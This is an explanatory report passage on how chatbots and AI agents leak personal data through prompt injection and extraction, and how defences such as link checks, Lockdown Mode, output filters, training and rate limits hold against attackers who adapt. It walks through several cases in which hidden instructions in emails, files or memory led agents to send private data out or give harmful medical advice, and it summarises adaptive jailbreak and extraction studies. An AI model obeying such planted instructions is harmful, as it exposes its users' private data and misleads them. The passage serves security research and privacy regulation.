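| Radware reported it to OpenAI | 18 June 2025 | 26 September 2025 |
| OpenAI fixed it | Early August 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| Radware made it public | 18 September 2025 | 8 January 2026 |

OpenAI's first fix stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address before opening it. ChatGPT could still open addresses exactly as an attacker had written them, and Radware found that the choice of addresses could convey private data. According to Goodin, OpenAI's second fix stops ChatGPT from opening a link in an email unless the link is in a well-known public index or the user supplied it in the chat. The second fix doesn't stop hidden instructions from reaching the model or from influencing actions that don't involve opening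 a link.

ZombieAgent also used memory. OpenAI had tried to separate memory from connected accounts by preventing a chat from using memory after it had used an account, but a chat could still read memory first and the account afterwards. If a user shared a file containing hidden instructions, ChatGPT could save them as memories and follow them in later conversations. Radware showed that an attacker could repeatedly obtain data this way, or change a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies the same risk in coding agents, which keep memory in files.

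Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in publicising such attacks. But OpenAI acknowledged the first vulnerability, and the company that runs OpenAI's bug-reporting programme reproduced the second. Radware told The Record that it had not seen anyone use ShadowLeak in a real attack (*OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*).

### Restricting outgoing links

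Willison (2026), a software developer who collects such cases, argues that prompt injection can steal data only if the system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and has some way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft even if the model obeys the attacker. The last is usually the easiest to remove, because a chatbot that can't read private data or outside text is much less useful.

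Letting a chatbot contact only approved websites is a simple way to keep it from sending private data to attackers, but approved sites can forward visitors elsewhere, and some let anyone store data on them. In January 2026, Willison described an attack that made the email assistant Superhuman send the contents of emails to a form on Google's site, which the assistant was allowed to contact. In another case that month, Claude Cowork could send files to Anthropic's own service, where an attacker with an account could collect them.

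OpenAI instead checks the exact address. It keeps an index of public web pages found by a crawler that has no access to anyone's conversations. If an address was already in the index, it is unlikely to contain Ines's private data, so the agent can open it automatically. Otherwise, the software has the agent try another site or warns the user.

The check still permits small leaks, because someone who runs two public pages can learn the answer to one yes-or-no question from which page is visited. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests blocking repeated visits to the same address, which would make it harder to build up a longer message. It also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of their products.

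Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude. The chatbot could open addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had returned, but it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher had used this exception to obtain a user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memory. Radware had disclosed a similar gap in ChatGPT's first fix six months earlier.

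Anthropic closed the gap by removing the exception that let Claude's tool follow links from one page to the next, which makes the tool significantly less useful for research. Turning off connected accounts would not have been enough because, as Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* points out, even a basic Claude session has access to past conversations and memory.

### Asking the user and separating text

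If OpenAI's software detects that a link would send information from the conversation to a third party, it can show the user the information and ask for confirmation. Users can still open unusual but legitimate links this way. But OpenAI acknowledges that frequent warnings teach people to click through them, and a user who doesn't know about the hidden instructions may see no reason to refuse.

Developers also exempt some actions from user approval to avoid asking too often. Microsoft let Copilot Cowork send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. In May 2026, Willison described how such a message could include an image from an attacker's website. When the user opened the message, loading the image could send data to that site.

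A more fundamental approach is to separate trusted text from untrusted text, ideally so that the model takes instructions only from Ines and treats her emails purely as information. Labelling the emails as untrusted may help, but the model still reads them and may obey them. A stricter system would enforce the separation outside the model, for example by blocking outgoing messages once the chatbot has read an email from a stranger. OpenAI uses a version of this reasoning when it looks for places where untrusted content can lead to a dangerous action. Such a rule can easily miss a case, as OpenAI's partial separation of memory from connected accounts did when it blocked one order of events but not the other.

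Strict separation also blocks some useful work. Ines might ask her chatbot to answer an email in which her accountant requests her new address and explains where to send it. The chatbot would have to follow instructions from an email, use private data and send it to someone else. The attack involves the same steps and differs only in the sender's intentions.

### What limits cost compared with training

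ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode shows how much a strict limit can reduce a chatbot's usefulness. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the setting limits or turns off live web access, Deep Research, connected accounts, file downloads and several other features. Web browsing uses stored copies of pages, so no request reaches an attacker's site. OpenAI introduced the setting for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June, but says most users don't need it. Willison takes the setting's existence as a sign that ChatGPT's defaults don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

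A flaw in ChatGPT's preview of web code also let an attacker get around Lockdown Mode's restrictions and obtain chat data, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found the flaw in the desktop app and that OpenAI fixed it on 18 September.

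Training the model to resist attacks reduces its usefulness much less, because every feature can stay on. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the model refuse. The company is less optimistic about separate filters that try to recognise malicious text, because a well-written attack looks like ordinary correspondence and the filter often lacks the context to tell them apart.

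A model that usually resists attack emails will still sometimes fail. If each email has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The attacker can also study the failures and rewrite the email, as Radware did. A limit on outgoing data works however persuasive the email is, provided the developer has covered every route out. If researchers find a missed route, the developer can close it and check that it stays closed. Correcting a model's judgement and checking that the correction lasts is much harder.

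Training is still necessary because some attacks work without sending data out. OpenAI warns on its help page for Lockdown Mode, which Willison quotes, that instructions in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still make an answer less accurate. Blocking outgoing data would not stop a chatbot from giving Ines bad medical advice based on a false entry in its memory.

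## How long defences hold against attackers who adapt

A static test of a chatbot's defences reuses prompts that have worked before, unchanged, and counts how many still succeed. In an adaptive test, the attacker learns about the defence, sees which attempts it blocks and changes the attack. Unit 42's 2024 tests of 17 chatbot products were static and found almost no leaks. Breitenbach and Wood used an adaptive attack to get past OpenAI's first repetition filter within about six weeks of the original attack's publication.

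### Why a static test overstates protection

A defence can pass a static test because it removes the weakness that the prompts exploit or because it only detects those prompts, and the score is the same in both cases. Detection is the more likely explanation if the developer built the defence from the same or similar prompts, as with OpenAI's first repetition filter.

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) measured how much adapting to a defence helps with membership inference, an attack that tries to work out whether particular data was in a training set. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the attack ranks an item from the training set above one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5. A defence that removed selected tokens cut the original attack's score to 0.548, but attackers who knew about the removal looked for other traces and reached 0.694. No defence in the study reduced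 adaptive attacks to chance at the scale of production systems. The defence failed in the same way as the repetition filter, by removing one sign and leaving others, although membership inference doesn't recover private data such as phone numbers.

Anyone testing a defence against adaptive attackers must decide how much those attackers know. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) considers a defence that makes a model give false answers to ordinary questions about protected details. The simplest adaptive attacker in the paper discovers the deception, for example because a home address turns out to be wrong, and tries other questions. The best-informed attacker has the model's weights and knows the training settings and some of the real details.

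### Twelve defences and a contest

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the best-known adaptive test of language-model defences. The team attacked 12 defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Three of the researchers had also worked on the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT, but here the team tested jailbreaks and prompt injection and did not try to recover training data.

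| Type of defence | Examples | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Adds markers or reminders about which instructions to follow | 95% to 99% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | 90% to 94%, but 71% for PIGuard |
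| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't meant to know about | Over 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. MELON's figure is for an attacker who knew how the defence worked. When the attacker didn't know, the attack succeeded 76% of the time.

The attacks used known types of methods. In one, a language model proposed a prompt, a second model scored the result, and the first revised its most promising attempts, for up to 800 queries. Another used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power and, when testing filters, gave the search access to the filter's confidence score, which few real attackers would have.

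The results for GPT-5 Mini show how misleading a static test can be. With no added defence, the standard attack prompt never worked on it, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases, with a median of 58 queries per successful search. Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate to 47%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%. But the PIGuard and Protect AI filters each reduced the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

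The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an AI agent to read while it worked on someone else's task, and tried to make it do something harmful, without being told whether a defence was present. Together they beat every challenge. For some pairings of model and defence, fewer than 1 in 100 submissions worked, but participants sent in enough that some still succeeded. The automated search attempted 29 of the challenges and succeeded in 69% of them. At least one participant succeeded in each of those 29, though no individual had an overall success rate above 75%.

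Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent plans all its actions before reading any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. This exception is important because such a defence can work without detecting an attack, though only for tasks that the agent can plan in advance.

Later work found a smaller gap between static and adaptive tests. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested defences on one small open model. Averaged over the defences, the most successful static attack on each worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases, since the static tests used 420 cases and the adaptive tests used 40 of those, which the team describes as vulnerable.

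In the same study, the team trained models against a varied set of attacks and had the models check whether each action served the user's task. Six kinds of adaptive attack then each succeeded less than 10% of the time, and about 3% to 4% on average. The defence's developers ran these tests themselves, and outsiders have yet to try to break it. Still, the results give some reason for optimism because they suggest that some trained defences are harder for adaptive attackers to defeat than others.

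### What carries over to personal data

The success rates in *The Attacker Moves Second* don't measure how often an attacker could recover personal data. Once an attacker has persuaded it, any capable model can write a phishing email or send a message, but it can give a person's phone number only if it has memorised the number and the prompt retrieves it. ChatGPT's wrong answers about infrequent Enron email addresses showed this limit.

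An attacker also gets less feedback when a model remembers data poorly than when it refuses to reveal it. A search improves its prompts by comparing successes with failures. A refusal is easy to recognise, but to check whether a phone number is correct, the attacker might have to call it, which would be impractical after each of 800 queries. Adaptive methods should therefore work better against refusals than against weak memory.

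The results apply most directly to the private data in chatbot memory and connected accounts, because attackers reach it through prompt injection. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026) tested AI agents that handled private information for their users. Without a defence, the agents protected it in only 35.5% of cases. Every defence helped against ordinary attackers without making the agents less useful, but all did significantly worse against attackers who planned their approach. Using models with extra safety training as guards brought no marked improvement.

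### Attackers who reuse what they find

*PII-Scope* tested adaptive attacks directly on personal data. Nakka and colleagues tried to get GPT-J, an open base model, to reveal the email addresses of 308 people in the Enron archive. They chose people whose addresses were all at different domains so the attacker couldn't copy a target's domain from the examples.

The attacker started with 64 other people's names and addresses and used them to train a soft prompt, a set of numbers fed to the model before the question in place of words. After each round, the attacker added the correct addresses to the examples and trained again. Over ten rounds, the average extraction rate rose from 4.0–7.3%, depending on the wording of the question, to 8.3–10.5%. Most of the gain came in the first five rounds.

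Varying the soft prompts and questions may have helped the attacker more than learning over ten rounds. With only the original 64 examples, 164 combinations of soft prompt and question together found 21.7% of the addresses. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the ten-round results, because it counts an address if any combination found it, while those results are averages for single prompts. In both cases, the attacker needs the model's weights to train a soft prompt and some way to confirm which addresses are right. GPT-J also had no safety training to overcome.

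The combined attack that More and colleagues tested works because different prompts and versions of a model recover different text. Some passages appeared only in response to shorter prompts. Larger models and later training snapshots also missed some passages that smaller or earlier ones produced. The attacker extracted up to twice as much text by combining these sources. Combining several model sizes raised recovery of personal data from 22% to 31%.

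Developers usually patch one product at a time, so if an older or smaller model trained on the same data remains available, an attacker can try that one as well. Nobody can recall the weights of an open model. However, successive versions of a commercial chatbot may differ more in their training data than snapshots of one model do. More and colleagues also had the true text to check against, while an attacker would have to pick the right answer out of many wrong ones, which becomes more work with every model added.

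### One known secret and everyone's phone number

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compared how long different defences lasted against an automated attacker. The team put three secrets, including an access token, in the system prompt of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker sent ten prompts in each round and used the replies to write the next ten. The team turned off Gemini's own safety filters to isolate the effect of each defence.

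| Defence | Round in which nearly everything leaked |
|---|---|
| Screening of the user's messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority for the developer's instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Never, in 500 rounds |

None of these defences had failed completely after 25 rounds, and the one that went on to last 277 rounds had leaked only a fragment of its instructions by then. The attacker learned little for most of the rounds, then found an approach that revealed nearly everything at once. A developer who stopped testing after a few hundred prompts would have had little warning of this.

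The output filter was ordinary software that compared each reply with the system prompt and blocked any match. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although they describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. The filter has an advantage over asking the model to protect itself, because a persuasive prompt can't change the result of a text comparison.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Like the filter, the scoring software searched for literal matches, so it counted as leaks much the same replies that the filter blocked. If the model had spelled out a secret letter by letter or put it in code, the reply could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. The team acknowledges this limitation. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing and which the paper recommends.

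The study also shows that weak defences can work better together. With every defence except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest leak score was too low for any of the three secrets to have been revealed.

An output filter suits this task because the developer knows the secrets, there are only three, and no user ever needs to see them. Personal data in a model's weights meets none of these conditions. The developer doesn't know which details the model has memorised. A list covering everyone would need constant updating and would itself be a privacy risk. Scrambling the entries would give limited protection, because a thief who knew the method could scramble all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and look for matches.

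The filter would also need to detect when a number is private. If it blocked everything that looked like a phone number, it would hide the numbers of hospitals and restaurants. If it blocked only listed numbers, it might stop the people on the list from using their own. A developer could reasonably list someone's number at that person's request, but the model might still write it out in words, which the filter could miss.

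### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt has probability p of producing a leak. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, N of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a probability p of 0.001 of succeeding and the attacker tries 1,000 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A patch that cuts p tenfold reduces that chance to about 10%, but an attacker who then makes ten times as many attempts raises it back to about 63%.

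| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) applied this formula to training data. In the usual test of memorisation, researchers prompt the model once and make it choose the most probable token at every step. This test would have classed one of their example passages as safe, because the correct token was only the second most probable at one step and the model produced the wrong text. With ordinary random sampling, however, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the passage exactly, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

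The researchers calculated p for 250 Wikipedia passages from the model's token probabilities, then generated 1,000 continuations of each. The results matched the formula's predictions. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a privacy auditing toolkit, includes the same measure. These tests give the model the text before each passage, so they show how repeated attempts affect the risk but not how likely a stranger is to find someone's number.

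The formula also shows the limits of what a run of failures can prove. In June 2026, Willison described an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 that had not revealed a secret in about 6,000 attempts to extract it. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the result would be good evidence that p was below about 0.05%. If p were 0.05%, another 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. The failures provide even less evidence about an attack that nobody has tried.

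Repeating an attack can also lead a test to report a leak that never happened. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that if an automated judge wrongly reports success at rate f, the chance of at least one false report in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N. If f is 1%, the chance over 100 attempts is 63%.

### When attempts are not independent

The simple formula overstates the risk if success rates differ between targets. Suppose the model has memorised nothing about half the people an attacker might target, and each of the others has a 0.2% chance of being exposed per attempt. The average is still 0.1%. But an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts to expose one randomly chosen person has only about a 43% chance of succeeding, because no number of attempts can expose data the model doesn't hold.

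*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) analyses this difference for jailbreaks. The simple formula works with the average success rate if every attempt uses a new, randomly chosen request, but not if the attacker keeps repeating one request. In the example above, a spammer who makes one attempt for each of 1,000 random people still has about a 63% chance of finding at least one address. Making more attempts helps an attacker who would accept anybody's data more than one who wants a particular person's.

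Nakka and colleagues' tests on GPT-J show how large the error can be when a formula assumes that every person has the same chance of exposure on every query. The best single query built around a name recovered 2.6% of the addresses. At that rate, the formula predicts that 256 queries would recover nearly all of them, but the queries recovered 14.0%. Some of the prompts were worse than the best one, but this alone can't explain the gap, because the formula still predicts 49% at a tenth of that rate.

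Prompt-injection results follow the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for 100, which is far too high. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why such curves flatten. For each target, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially as attempts increase. The average over all targets falls much more slowly, because the hardest targets make up a growing share of those not yet broken.

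Repeating an attack prompt adds nothing to a test if the model always gives the same reply. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) finds that replies vary only when there is randomness in the prompt, the model or the defence, and recommends counting how many of the replies differ.

When an attacker uses each failure to improve the next prompt, p, the chance that a prompt succeeds, rises during the attack, so a calculation based on early results overestimates how well the defence will hold. In the tests by Deep and colleagues, the attacker's success rate stayed near zero for dozens or hundreds of rounds and then jumped.

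### Rate limits and account bans

A developer can also reduce N, the number of attempts an attacker can make. Hayes and colleagues suggest estimating how many queries an attacker can make and limiting the rate so that extraction would require more queries than that. Ordinary limits are far too high, because businesses send a lot of legitimate queries. In September 2024 even OpenAI's $5 tier allowed 500 GPT-4 queries a minute, according to More and colleagues, so an attacker could make 1,000 attempts in two minutes.

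Banning an account is more effective than limiting its attempts per minute because a ban ends the attempts from that account. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a provider closes each account after 50 suspicious attempts, one account has about a 5% chance of obtaining the data. An attacker needs 20 accounts to make 1,000 attempts, and each account may require a new phone number or payment card. In the book experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, a cap of 1,000 attempts would have stopped the jailbreak of GPT-4.1 for *Harry Potter*, which took 5,179 attempts, but not the jailbreak of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took 258.

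Bans work only if the provider can recognise an attack. Hundreds of nearly identical requests for one person's address are easy to spot. Requests to continue old emails or translate a contact page may look like normal use, especially if the attacker spreads them over many accounts. Neither limits nor bans affect someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

### The case for patches

A patch can be worth having even if a determined attacker will eventually get past it. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for one success, so cutting p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 raises the average from 1,000 attempts to 10,000. Someone looking for a former partner's address might pay for that many attempts, but a spammer probably wouldn't, because spammers can buy addresses cheaply elsewhere.

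Patches work best against casual leaks, where no attacker is adapting to get around them. If ten million ordinary conversations each have a one-in-a-million chance of exposing someone's details, about ten people are affected. Cutting the chance tenfold reduces that to about one. Nasr and colleagues similarly consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, although filters do poorly against determined ones.

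A patch also gives the developer more time to respond. When Deep and colleagues tested models without any added defence, GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal all three in a single reply, which would give a provider much longer to notice the attack.

Resistance to prompt injection has improved. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8, and attacks on Opus 5's browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. But one model's resistance can vary greatly between products. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the earlier Opus 4.6 never worked in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th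 attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

Willison agrees that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. Leaks of personal data often do such damage, because a person can't replace a home address or a medical history as easily as a company can replace a stolen access token.

### The European test for an anonymous model

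European data protection law sets a stricter standard than making attacks difficult. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considered when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to the operation of an anonymous model, as long as that involves no other personal data.

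According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the likelihood of extracting a person's data directly from the model must be "insignificant" for everyone whose data the developer used in training. The likelihood of obtaining that data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. Regulators should consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, including the cost, time and available technology.

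The opinion gives no numerical threshold. To apply the formula, regulators would have to consider how many attempts an attacker could realistically make (N) as well as the chance that each one succeeds (p), and the people most at risk as well as the average. A 10% chance of exposure after 1,000 easy attempts would be hard to call insignificant. A low average leak rate wouldn't make the risk insignificant either if the model had thoroughly memorised a few people's details.

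The EDPB tells regulators to consider direct access to a model as well as queries. Patches can help with only part of this test because, as the EDPB notes, measures that affect a model's output may do nothing against direct extraction. Earlier measures, such as leaving personal data out of the training set or using differential privacy, matter more.

The opinion also states that withstanding well-known attacks is evidence only that a model resists those attacks. Regulators may expect a different level of testing for a public model, which an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods, than for one that only a company's employees can use.

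A model that fails the test is not automatically illegal. Its developer needs a lawful basis for handling the personal data in it, and one possible basis requires weighing the developer's interests against those of the people affected. In that weighing, safeguards can count in the developer's favour even if they don't make the model anonymous. For example, a filter that blocks most requests for private phone numbers could help a company justify running its chatbot.
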